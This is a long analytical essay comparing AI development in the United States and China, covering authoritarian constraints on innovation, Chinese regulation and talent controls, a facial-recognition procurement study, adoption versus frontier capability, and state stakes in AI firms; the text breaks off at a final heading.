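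Guo and Xu add that China suffers from chronic soft budget constraints. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term for a firm's expectation that the state will cover its losses, which weakens its reason to stop failing projects. Suppose a state bank has lent 100 million yuan to build a data centre that turns out to have few customers. Another 50 million would finish it and bring in 60 million. The bank would lose 90 million by finishing it, compared with 100 million by stopping, so it sensibly lends more. But a builder who expects this has little reason to avoid bad projects.

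Xu and Yingyi Qian argued in a 1998 paper that officials who cannot stop bad projects later will screen proposals more heavily at the start, and so will reject or delay good ideas that look uncertain. State finance should therefore do worst when nobody knows which approach will work, and better when a foreign rival has already shown which one does.

Guo and Xu predict isolated successes like DeepSeek, which they compare to Sputnik, but not the succession of breakthroughs that makes an industrial revolution. They also expect shortages of computing power, money and trust to hold back Chinese models abroad. In 2026, however, DeepSeek raised billions of dollars and Xiaomi's models became popular on OpenRouter, which counts against part of their prediction. Low prices explain some of the popularity of Xiaomi's models, so it is weak evidence that they earn much revenue.

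Their claim about research is too strong. They write that major international AI awards have rarely, if ever, gone to work done at Chinese institutions. The security company Recorded Future (2025), in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, notes that researchers from ByteDance and Peking University won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2024. Demand for automation is also stronger in China than the theory suggests. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

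The historical claim is weaker still. Guo and Xu argue that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism, but only a small minority of British men could vote when Britain's began. Imperial Germany, also not a democracy, led the world in chemicals. Both countries did have courts that protected property fairly well, so the record supports a narrower claim about law better than one about elections.

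### Insecure property in Russia

Kiselev, an economist writing for the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, makes that narrower claim. In 2016 the state-owned Sberbank held a panel on technology at the St Petersburg economic forum, which Kiselev helped to organise. Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the organisers, "You want the milk without the cow." He meant that they wanted commercial technology without secure property, political competition and independent courts.

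Graham had already made the case at length in *Lonely Ideas* (2013), and the laser is a good example. The Soviet physicists Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics with the American Charles Townes for its underlying principles, but the commercial laser industry grew up mainly outside the Soviet Union.

Insecure property rights do the most harm to slow projects. If investors see a 5% chance each year that someone powerful will seize a company, they will expect about a 90% chance of still owning it after two years (0.95²) but only about 60% after ten (0.95¹⁰). They will therefore prefer a delivery app to a research laboratory, even if the laboratory would eventually be worth more.

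Kiselev's second mechanism is fear of displacement. New companies can make old ones worthless. If the owners of the old companies also control ministries and police, they can block newcomers or take them over. Kiselev gives the example of Iran, where Western sanctions in the 2010s sheltered local versions of Amazon and Uber from foreign competition. Members of the elite then seized the successful ones, the founders had no court to turn to, and many entrepreneurs gave up.

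Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled this fear in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) and found that rulers do not always act on it. Very secure rulers have little to fear from new technology, and rulers who face a foreign threat need it. Rulers are most likely to block it when competition for power is limited, they feel insecure and they face no foreign threat. China's leaders are well entrenched and see the United States as a rival, so under this model they have reason to encourage AI firms. Russia's rulers also face a foreign threat, which makes Kiselev's prediction of stagnation less certain than it sounds.

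The essay's best evidence is the success of Russians who left the country. Arkady Volozh, a founder of Yandex, built the computing company Nebius in the Netherlands, and it signed a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft in 2025. Former managers of the Russian bank Tinkoff founded Plata, a digital bank that is growing quickly in Latin America. By contrast, the Russian social network VK lost more than 80% of its share value in five years despite state support and little competition. Since the people who succeeded abroad had similar training to those who stayed, the contrast suggests that Russia does not lack talent.

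The comparison can't show that property law made the difference, because moving abroad also freed the founders from sanctions. Kiselev acknowledges that the war, sanctions and emigration all widened the gap. Graham's diagnosis is useful here because it predates Russia's annexation of Crimea and the Western sanctions that followed.

China is harder than Russia to reconcile with Kiselev's conclusion that rule by a small circle inevitably leads to technological stagnation. In the same essay, Kiselev names both DeepSeek and ChatGPT as products transforming the world economy. Kiselev also gives the value of China's stock market in 2020 as 80% of national output, compared with 45% in Russia and 195% in the United States. Authoritarian rule alone can't explain the large difference between Russia and China.

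### China's crackdown on its technology companies

Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese entrepreneurs learned how insecure their property was. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Within days they halted the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, and Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. In 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, officials ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi days after the company listed in New York, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects.

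Alibaba's shares lost about four-fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. Pandemic lockdowns and rising American interest rates caused some of that fall, so the figure overstates the crackdown's effect. But the crackdown still came at a bad time for Chinese AI, because the Chinese companies best able to afford work like OpenAI's were trying to placate regulators between the announcements of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022.

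The damage was evidently not permanent, because founders and investors came back once the government wanted what private companies were selling. Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023, Alibaba later planned to spend heavily on AI, and Xi Jinping received Ma and other business leaders in February 2025. Private owners still have no protection if the government changes its mind, whereas Anthropic could sue the Pentagon in 2026 and go on criticising it.

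### Testing models before release

China's content rules affect AI developers more directly. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register its algorithm, which Recorded Future considers a formality. It must then file the generative AI service itself. Two levels of government test the model, which can take months or longer, and the company has to fix whatever they object to. The 2023 rules require models to uphold "core socialist values" and hold the provider responsible for what its model writes. Under a 2024 draft technical standard, developers were to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of its material was illegal or "unhealthy".

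Filtering training data makes a model somewhat less capable. DeepSeek removed contentious material from the training data of its V2 model and reported that the model did slightly worse on questions about morality that reflect American values. The model matched or beat its competitors on most other subjects in the same test. The loss is small and has little bearing on code or mathematics.

The rules also leave room for research. The first draft of the 2023 measures covered all research and development of generative AI, but the final version applied only to services for the public. Recorded Future therefore judged in May 2025 that the system was delaying public products but was unlikely to impede frontier research. This is plausible, but delaying products can also hinder research. Nearly all leading developers want to sell to the public, and a late launch deprives them of revenue and of the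 user data that Guo and Xu consider essential for improving a model.

Evidence since then mostly supports the judgement. Xiaomi and Meituan have found users quickly, at least among developers abroad, whom the Chinese rules don't cover. Hangzhou offers a modest sum towards registration, which suggests that compliance is a burden for small companies but hardly prohibitive for a large developer. But regulators may be watching the leading firms more closely. *Побоюються витоку технологій* (InternetUA, 2026) relays a September Gizmodo report that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

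### Keeping people and technology in the country

In 2026 the Chinese government extended its AI controls from model output to developers' travel. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long applied such limits to sensitive researchers and managers of state companies. Officials choose whom to restrict based on each person's importance to national technology goals, not just job title, according to Business Today (2026).

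The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* reports that investment rules in force since July also limit companies' freedom to send technical staff abroad. Since 15 September, border rules have allowed officials to stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology-export regulations in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. The internet regulator said ordinary travellers have nothing to fear, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026).

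Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃馨慧, 2026), a summary of that report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, notes that the requirement is not a blanket ban and that nobody outside government knows how many families it covers.

Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots and a base in Singapore, for $2 billion. The deal alarmed officials, and Beijing blocked it in April. Chinese founders can now expect less from a foreign buyer, which lowers the reward for starting a company that might attract one.

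Travel limits can help China in the short run by keeping experienced people at home. They may do more harm later, because a young researcher can avoid them by leaving before becoming important. Bloomberg's report raised this possibility, but the limits are too new for anyone to have measured this effect. China has become less dependent on people returning from abroad. A study by Ryan Allen of Soka University of America, cited by Recorded Future, found that 29 of 31 core contributors to DeepSeek's papers had taken all their degrees in China. The new limits could persuade researchers like these to leave early.

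In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public. A company that publishes its models would therefore be little affected, while one installing an unpublished model on a foreign customer's machines might need a licence. ChinaTalk reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

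### A technology that autocrats want

These controls all rest on the assumption that political power and innovation conflict. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found a case in which the two reinforce each other. The researchers asked whether Chinese police forces buy facial recognition in response to protest, whether it works, and how the sales affect the companies.

The economists matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 to government purchases from 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition software. They first estimated, for each prefecture (a unit roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings) and each quarter:

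AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, and the quarter effect removes anything that affected the whole country at once. With these removed, a prefecture's police still buy more after an unusually restless quarter. When unrest rises by one standard deviation (a measure of its normal variation), police purchases rise by about 0.2 standard deviations.

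Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues also used weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it has no other obvious effect on whether police buy facial recognition. When they counted only the unrest predicted by local weather on days of protest elsewhere in China, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

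The purchases seem to work as the police intended. Weather that favours protest led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more of this software. A one-standard-deviation increase in the software cut the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter, and the software combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-police bodies made no clear difference.

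To measure the effect on companies, Beraja and colleagues looked at each firm's first police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest. Within two years, these firms had registered about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms were also roughly three times as likely to start exporting. The economists found no sign that rivals without contracts produced less.

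A likely reason is access to police data. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in the north-east, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. A company that learns from records on that scale can use what it learns in products for shops and banks.

The study's use of weather makes a coincidence unlikely, but the size of the benefit is less certain. When Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with other government contracts in the same places with unrest, the extra output ranged from four to ten products depending on the method, and one of the six estimates was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They counted registered products, which they describe as mostly small inventions, and could not tell whether facial recognition drew people and money away from other kinds of AI.

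Even so, the study refutes the claim that autocracy stifles all advanced technology. It cites an American government test of facial-recognition accuracy in which Chinese companies took the top four places, and Chinese and Russian companies together took five of the top ten. These results are also hard to reconcile with Kiselev's argument. Property was no safer in Russia for makers of facial recognition than for anyone else, but the state wanted their product.

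### From facial recognition to general-purpose models

In an earlier version of their paper, Beraja and colleagues name two conditions for autocracy and innovation to reinforce each other. The technology must strengthen the ruler, and the ruler's purchases must also stimulate innovation in other uses. Facial recognition met both conditions.

General-purpose models meet the first only in part. They can help censors read millions of messages and help police search records. But unlike facial-recognition cameras, they can also give citizens information the government doesn't want them to have, so officials test chatbots before release.

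The second condition fits language models less well. Facial-recognition companies gained access to images that only the state could supply. Language models learn mostly from text and code that developers can collect without a police contract, and Guo and Xu argue that censorship and bureaucratic divisions make Chinese data worse. State records could still be valuable for specialised models in medicine or industry, but frontier developers' main shortage is chips, which police contracts don't provide.

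The result therefore probably applies to surveillance tools built on general-purpose models, and perhaps to military tools, but not to the models themselves. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute most of China's AI innovation to repression, and they warn that a risk of expropriation could cancel the benefit.

### Separating political control from sanctions and income

A Chinese lag in AI could come from political control, export controls on chips or low income per person. Guo and Xu combine all three in one argument, which makes the argument hard to test, but each cause should have different observable effects.

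American limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so they can't explain why no Chinese company released a similar chatbot first. Political control might, since the crackdown on Chinese technology companies had just ended, but no company in democratic Europe or Japan released one first either.

Comparing countries of similar income weakens the strong version of the argument. Brazil and Mexico are democracies with incomes per head not far from China's, and neither has a developer to rival DeepSeek, though China's much larger economy probably explains much of that. The United Arab Emirates is a better test because it is rich, has unelected rulers, and can buy American chips under licence. If it still can't produce competitive models with enough money and chips, its political system becomes a more likely cause, but so does its small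 population.

Researchers could also compare the models' performance by subject. Censorship should do the most harm in history, politics and ethics, and very little in mathematics or programming. A chip shortage should lower performance in every subject, most of all for models that need the largest training runs. If Chinese developers get as much ability from a given amount of computing power as American ones but trail overall, the shortage matters more than the censorship. DeepSeek's small loss on moral questions is consistent with censorship but too small to explain a general lag.

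Companies' sales and expansion provide a third kind of evidence. A company held back by China's low incomes should do much better once it can sell abroad, while one held back by fear of its own government should hesitate to expand even when it has cash and customers. Surveys of founders might reveal this, although founders in China have reason to be careful about how they answer.

No test will completely separate the effects of authoritarian control from those of sanctions, because sanctions partly depend on how a country is governed. Russia lost legal access to advanced chips after it invaded Ukraine, a decision that no Russian court or parliament was free to stop, so much of that shortage can fairly be attributed to authoritarian rule. China's case is less clear. The US government cites military-civil fusion to justify its chip controls, but it also wants to keep its lead in technology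 and might restrict a democratic China as well. In the 1980s it used tariffs and a trade agreement to restrain the chip industry of Japan, a democracy and an ally.

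## The case that adoption matters more than the frontier

Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips in the 1980s, but the rest of Japan's economy never did the same, though many Americans expected it to. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the United States stayed ahead because its firms used computers more widely than Japanese firms did, regardless of who made the chips.

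If the same holds for AI, a country could gain as much as the leader even if its best model lags behind. Several American analysts now say this about China. Ding is more sceptical, because he finds China worse at spreading technology than at developing it.

### Why spread can matter more than invention

Economists call steam power, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. Almost every industry can use them, they keep improving for decades, and their full benefits come only after users reorganise their work. The economist Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1900 and about half of it two decades later. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers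 could arrange a factory around the flow of work.

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) applies this history to rivalry between states. Ding argues that a country gains more from slow improvement across its whole economy than from dominating the newest industries and collecting their profits, which is commonly seen as the way to rise. In his account, the larger gains go to countries with many competent engineers, even if the best scientists work elsewhere. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through its factories and grew faster.

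A follower with weaker models could gain more from AI than the leader if its firms used them more widely. Suppose, hypothetically, that the leader's models raise output by 30% in the jobs that use them, and firms use them in 20% of jobs. Total output rises by 6%. A follower whose models add only 20%, but in 40% of jobs, gains 8%. This depends on the second-best model still being useful, which is much more likely for checking invoices than for breaking into a defended computer network.

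In a 2023 paper on China's "diffusion deficit", Ding found that the country ranked far higher on international measures of inventing technology than on measures of spreading it. The Soviet Union had the same weakness after 1945. By Ding's count, about 160 American universities around 2020 employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with about 30 in China. These figures predate China's boom in free AI models, which has made one part of adoption much cheaper but hasn't supplied the engineers that a small manufacturer needs to install a model and keep it working.

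### AI Plus and cheap models

The State Council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is China's main attempt to fix this. It calls for AI-equipped devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70% "penetration" by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which puts the second target in 2029, calls the goals vague and difficult to quantify. A phone might count even if its owner never opens its AI assistant. China could therefore meet the targets without producing anything more, and local officials seeking promotion have reason to count generously.

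Cheap models make the goals more realistic. In January 2026 Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Both scored 47 on the same index of benchmark results, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Companies can also adapt the open-weight model, and no foreign government can switch it off. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* explains that developers give the model away to attract users and then charge for installing and supporting it.

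Americans disagree about how deliberate this is. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that Beijing uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent on China, and compared them to the cheap Huawei equipment that American telephone companies later had to remove. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or fell back on it for lack of chips. Both are probably true, since a company short of computing power benefits when customers run its models on their own machines, and a government that wants wide adoption has good reason to encourage this.

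Americans can also use China's open models for free. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the House committee found that Chinese models are widely used across the American economy, though their use is hard to track. China can win influence and some sales by releasing open models, but to gain more from them than its rivals do, it has to be better at using them.

### The two feedback loops

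Luong argues that it will be, because two feedback loops reinforce each other. In the first, which is digital, a Chinese developer publishes a model, others adapt it and publish their versions, and the next developer starts from the best of these. ByteDance, for example, used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to build a small program for captioning video, and in late 2025 it was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. By the end of that year, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

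The second loop runs through factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer adapts a small open model to its production line, the line generates data that can't be collected from the internet, and the data improve the model. In Luong's example, a factory in Guangdong used an AI inspection system to cut repair rates by 20% and save more than 1 million yuan a year. Small models connect the loops because they are the kind that the open ecosystem produces most easily and that factories mostly need. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who put the cost of small models at a tenth to a thirtieth of a frontier model's. Small models also need few advanced chips, so American export controls, which target the largest training runs, barely affect them.

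The evidence for the digital loop is good, at least as an account of how models spread, but the evidence for the physical loop is weaker. A saving of about $140,000 a year at one factory doesn't show that the factory's data improved a model anyone else uses. Manufacturers have little reason to share production data with competitors, and Luong quotes Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, calling China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also reports that Chinese robot makers still rely on chips and software from Nvidia, an American company, for physical AI.

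### How much each country uses AI

Surveys don't settle whether the US or China uses AI more. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, collects three that contradict one another, along with a count of factory robots.

| Measure | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS and Coleman Parkes) | July 2024 | 83% | 65% |
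| Organisations using AI (McKinsey) | March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft) | November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Factory robots in operation | 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

Even within one country, the measured adoption rate depends on whom a survey asks and what it counts as use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) found that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI. The US Census Bureau put the figure for American businesses at between 17% and 20% over the winter and spring of 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The gap of about fifty percentage points between these two respectable surveys is much larger than any difference between China and America in the table.

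So far, AI use is also a poor guide to its benefits. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Executives at Chinese companies seem no more satisfied. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports that almost half of the 205 executives in a Deloitte China survey said returns had fallen short of expectations, and that many could not calculate them. These results don't refute the adoption argument, since David's factory owners might have given similar answers in 1900, but they do mean that neither country has yet shown the economy-wide gains the argument is about.

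China's lead in factory robots so far mostly reflects automation rather than AI adoption. China has about five times as many of these robots as the United States, but also about four times as many people, and most of the machines repeat fixed movements. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that traditional industrial robots use little AI, and that Japanese and European firms still lead in making them. The robots could later become a route for AI into factories.

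Humanoid robots depend more on AI, and Chinese firms made about 90% of those shipped worldwide in 2025, according to ITIF's *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026). But the numbers are small. Unitree sold 5,500 of one model and AgiBot sold 5,168 of another, and sales figures don't show how many of the robots do useful work.

### What 1,181 AI developers build

The most systematic comparison of the two industries is *AI Development in the United States and China*, a study published on 17 August 2026 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND built a dataset from public records and did not send the companies a questionnaire, although Zhou (2026) calls the study a survey in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*.

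Liu Yiyang's abridged Chinese translation describes the method. RAND collected 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. It kept for-profit firms that are headquartered in the US or China and develop AI themselves, which left 743 American and 438 Chinese firms. Language models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then searched the web in January and February 2026 and classified each firm. People also classified 25 randomly chosen firms without seeing the models' answers, and RAND dropped any variable on which the people and the models agreed 90% of the time or less. Because the sample was small, agreement on 23 of the 25 firms is compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 99%.

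About 19% of the firms in each country train foundation models. The countries differ in what the rest of the industry builds. Among the Chinese firms, 26% make only software, compared with 61% of the American ones. Chinese firms are twice as likely to serve manufacturing (30% against 15%) and six times as likely to make humanoid robots (12% against 2%). American firms more often work in healthcare and the life sciences (28% against 17%). In both countries, 19% of the firms use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Chinese firms mostly use it to control robots, while American firms mostly use it to improve language models.

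All this supports the claim that Chinese AI leans towards the physical economy. It can't show that Chinese factories use more AI, because RAND left out companies that only buy or install it. RAND also relied mainly on English-language sources. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) notes that RAND could not identify the type of model for 56% of American and 68% of Chinese firms. Missing information probably lowers the Chinese counts, so the study, if anything, understates China's lead in robotics.

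The ownership figures complicate Luong's second loop. Of the Chinese developers, 56.6% belong to diversified groups such as carmakers or power companies, about twice the American share, and 16% build AI mainly for their own group's use. That puts developers close to real machines, but the data they gather may never leave the group.

RAND also tracked use through OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. In late 2024, American models handled 85 to 90% of the text passing through the site's seven most popular models, and Chinese models handled almost none. By April 2026 the two countries were level. But OpenRouter attracts cost-conscious developers, and a separate RAND analysis of worldwide web traffic found that Chinese models' share rose from 3% to only 13%.

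### If AI speeds up AI research

Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and later said the same of anyone who gained a monopoly in it. According to the Russian business outlet RBC, he revised the claim in November 2026, saying that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, which requires people and autonomous systems to work together. This position suits a country whose models trail and whose army is learning to use drones. His earlier claim is close to the main objection to the argument that adoption matters more than the frontier.

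The objection is that AI, unlike electricity, can help to invent better AI. If the best model speeds up its developer's researchers, they will build the next model sooner, and a small lead could grow until cheap models and busy factories no longer make up for it.

A faster leader does not necessarily get further ahead in time. Suppose a follower is six months behind and both gain one unit of ability a month, so the gap is 6 units. AI then doubles the leader's speed. The follower gets the same help six months later, when its own model is as good as the leader's was at the time of the speedup. By then the leader has gained 12 units and the follower 6, so the gap is 12. After that both advance at double speed and the gap stays at 12 units, which is still six months of progress at the new pace.

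The delay grows only if equally good AI helps the follower less. That could well happen to China, because AI systems that do research need chips. If the follower's speed rises by 50% instead of doubling, the gap after another year is 18 units, or nine months. The delay then grows by three months every year.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined the evidence that AI already speeds up research. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic's February report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In July METR noted that Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from the model Mythos Preview at about fourfold, while METR's research suggested about twofold. Both sources urged caution. Anthropic had also reported an eightfold rise in the code its staff added to its programs, but METR warned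 that the amount of code is a poor measure of research.

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job takes 56% as long as before, so research becomes about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, research would be only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR examines such bottlenecks in an analysis of Anthropic's figures, and says that colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

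AI progress sped up in 2024, but China did not fall further behind. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of four measures, a test that allows models five attempts and no outside tools. Luong notes that Chinese developers narrowed the gap during that period, partly because of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. They could learn the new method from papers and from other models' answers, but an advantage that came from thousands of AI systems doing research inside an American company would be harder to copy.

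Revenue could also widen the lead, because it buys more chips. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Todd also expects competition from open models to hold prices down, so China's cheap models may slow its rivals' growth even where customers don't choose them.

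### Evidence that would settle it

The clearest sign of a compounding lead would be that the follower falls more months behind over several generations of models. A widening gap in scores would not be enough, since faster progress widens the gap even when the follower stays the same number of months behind. The comparison should include models that companies use internally, because a developer whose AI does its research may have little reason to release its best system quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* covers one American company, and a fair comparison would need a similar study of a Chinese developer.

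The speed of research at Chinese laboratories would be just as informative. If it increases as much as it does at American companies with equally good models, the Chinese laboratories are following the same path a little later. If it increases much less despite equally good models, the likely reason is a shortage of computing power, and the delay should keep growing.

If adoption matters more than the frontier, Chinese factories that use AI should raise output per worker faster than similar factories that don't, and by more than American companies gain from using better models in offices and hospitals. Testing this would require surveying representative firms in both countries with the same questions and linking their answers to productivity records.

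## The case that the rival models are converging

Some legal scholars and policy analysts reject the assumption, common to the debates over innovation and adoption, that China directs its AI industry while the United States bargains with its own. In their view, private companies make most of the important decisions in China, while the US government buys shares, sets research goals and increasingly influences which models companies release.

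Cheng and Lim (2025) make this argument about China in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*. The Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (mid-2026) concludes that the United States and China are each closer to controlling what AI labs do than to owning them.

### The Chinese state as a minority shareholder

Pangyue Cheng and Ernest Lim, who teach law in Hong Kong and Singapore, studied 15 companies that China's science ministry named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. The ministry gave each one a field, such as self-driving cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. In December 2024, state bodies owned an average of 6.17% of these companies. That average overstates the typical holding, because ten of the 15 had no state shareholder and the camera maker Hikvision accounts for nearly half the total. Without Hikvision,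 the average falls to 3.6%.

A small stake can still give officials influence over a company. After China Mobile agreed to buy a stake in iFlytek, the speech-technology firm created a board strategy committee with at least one member nominated by China Mobile. A "golden share", often just 1% of a company, gives the state more power for less money by letting it veto decisions such as senior appointments. A fund under China's internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba.

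The state has personal ties to companies in which it owns no stake. The founders of Tencent and Baidu, for example, have held seats in national political bodies. Cheng and Lim argue that companies adjust their plans to what officials want without waiting for instructions. That is plausible but hard to test, because a company that anticipates an order behaves like one that agrees with the policy.

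### Bargaining with regulators and buyers

Chinese cities also attract AI companies by regulating them lightly. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis, although China had no national law on who was liable for their accidents. Baidu had more than 400 of the taxis there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. Meituan began flying delivery drones in Shenzhen in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator formally approved them.

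Companies have some influence over the rules too. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, used a seat on a national advisory body to propose policies for self-driving cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily. American companies can gain influence through government appointments. Cheng and Lim cite a Wall Street Journal count of more than thirty people with links to firms such as SpaceX, Tesla and Anduril who had taken posts since January 2025 in agencies that regulate those firms or buy from them.

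Cheng and Lim's evidence on procurement challenges the idea, which Beraja and colleagues favour, that police contracts help Chinese AI firms by giving them data. The facial-recognition company Yitu signed a contract with a railway police bureau requiring it to hand over all custom source code, return the data and keep no copies. Huawei's contract to run cloud services for Sichuan province sets a penalty of 30% of the contract's value for breaking similar rules. Cheng and Lim suggest that firms produce more software after such contracts because agencies pay them to adapt their products.

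Two contracts can't show what hundreds of others allow, and Cheng and Lim accept that some firms may get data informally. Paid adaptation also doesn't easily explain why police contracts led to more new software than other government contracts, which presumably involved adaptation too. Still, the documents show that Chinese agencies, like American ones, set out in writing who owns what. Yitu's terms were harsher than the usual American ones, which generally let contractors keep the rights to their inventions.

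### The Genesis Mission

The clearest American move towards state-set goals is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data on one platform and to list at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. Companies take part by signing research agreements, and any new spending depends on Congress.

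*America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, treats Genesis as a turn towards the kind of national mobilisation that Washington had long criticised. But while Hangzhou pays part of its AI companies' computing bills, the companies in Genesis are covering part of the government's. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in software and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The government's main call for research proposals offered $293 million, about an eighth as much. The credits may cost a company less than their stated value, and scientists who learn to use its products may later pay for them.

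By November 2026 the programme had 297 projects at 369 institutions and had expanded to 33 challenges, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Those figures measure activity, and the programme is still far from its goal of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade. Some of the money may not be new. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) recounts how Darío Gil, the official in charge, has had to rebut reports that the office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

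### Government shares in American companies

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded but not yet paid. The stake is larger than the Chinese state's in most of its AI champions, but it gives the US government less control than a Chinese golden share would, because it comes with no board seat and the government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government does have a golden share in U.S. Steel, which it demanded in 2025 before letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker.

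The US government could next take stakes in AI developers. In June 2026 Trump said it might do so in leading companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who agrees with Trump on little else, was also interested, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly wanted other leading developers to do the same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

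OpenAI would give away its shares so that the public could benefit from its growth, whereas companies sell stakes to Chinese guidance funds. Both arrangements create the same conflict of interest, because a government that profits from a company has less reason to regulate it strictly or welcome its competitors.

### The request about cryptography

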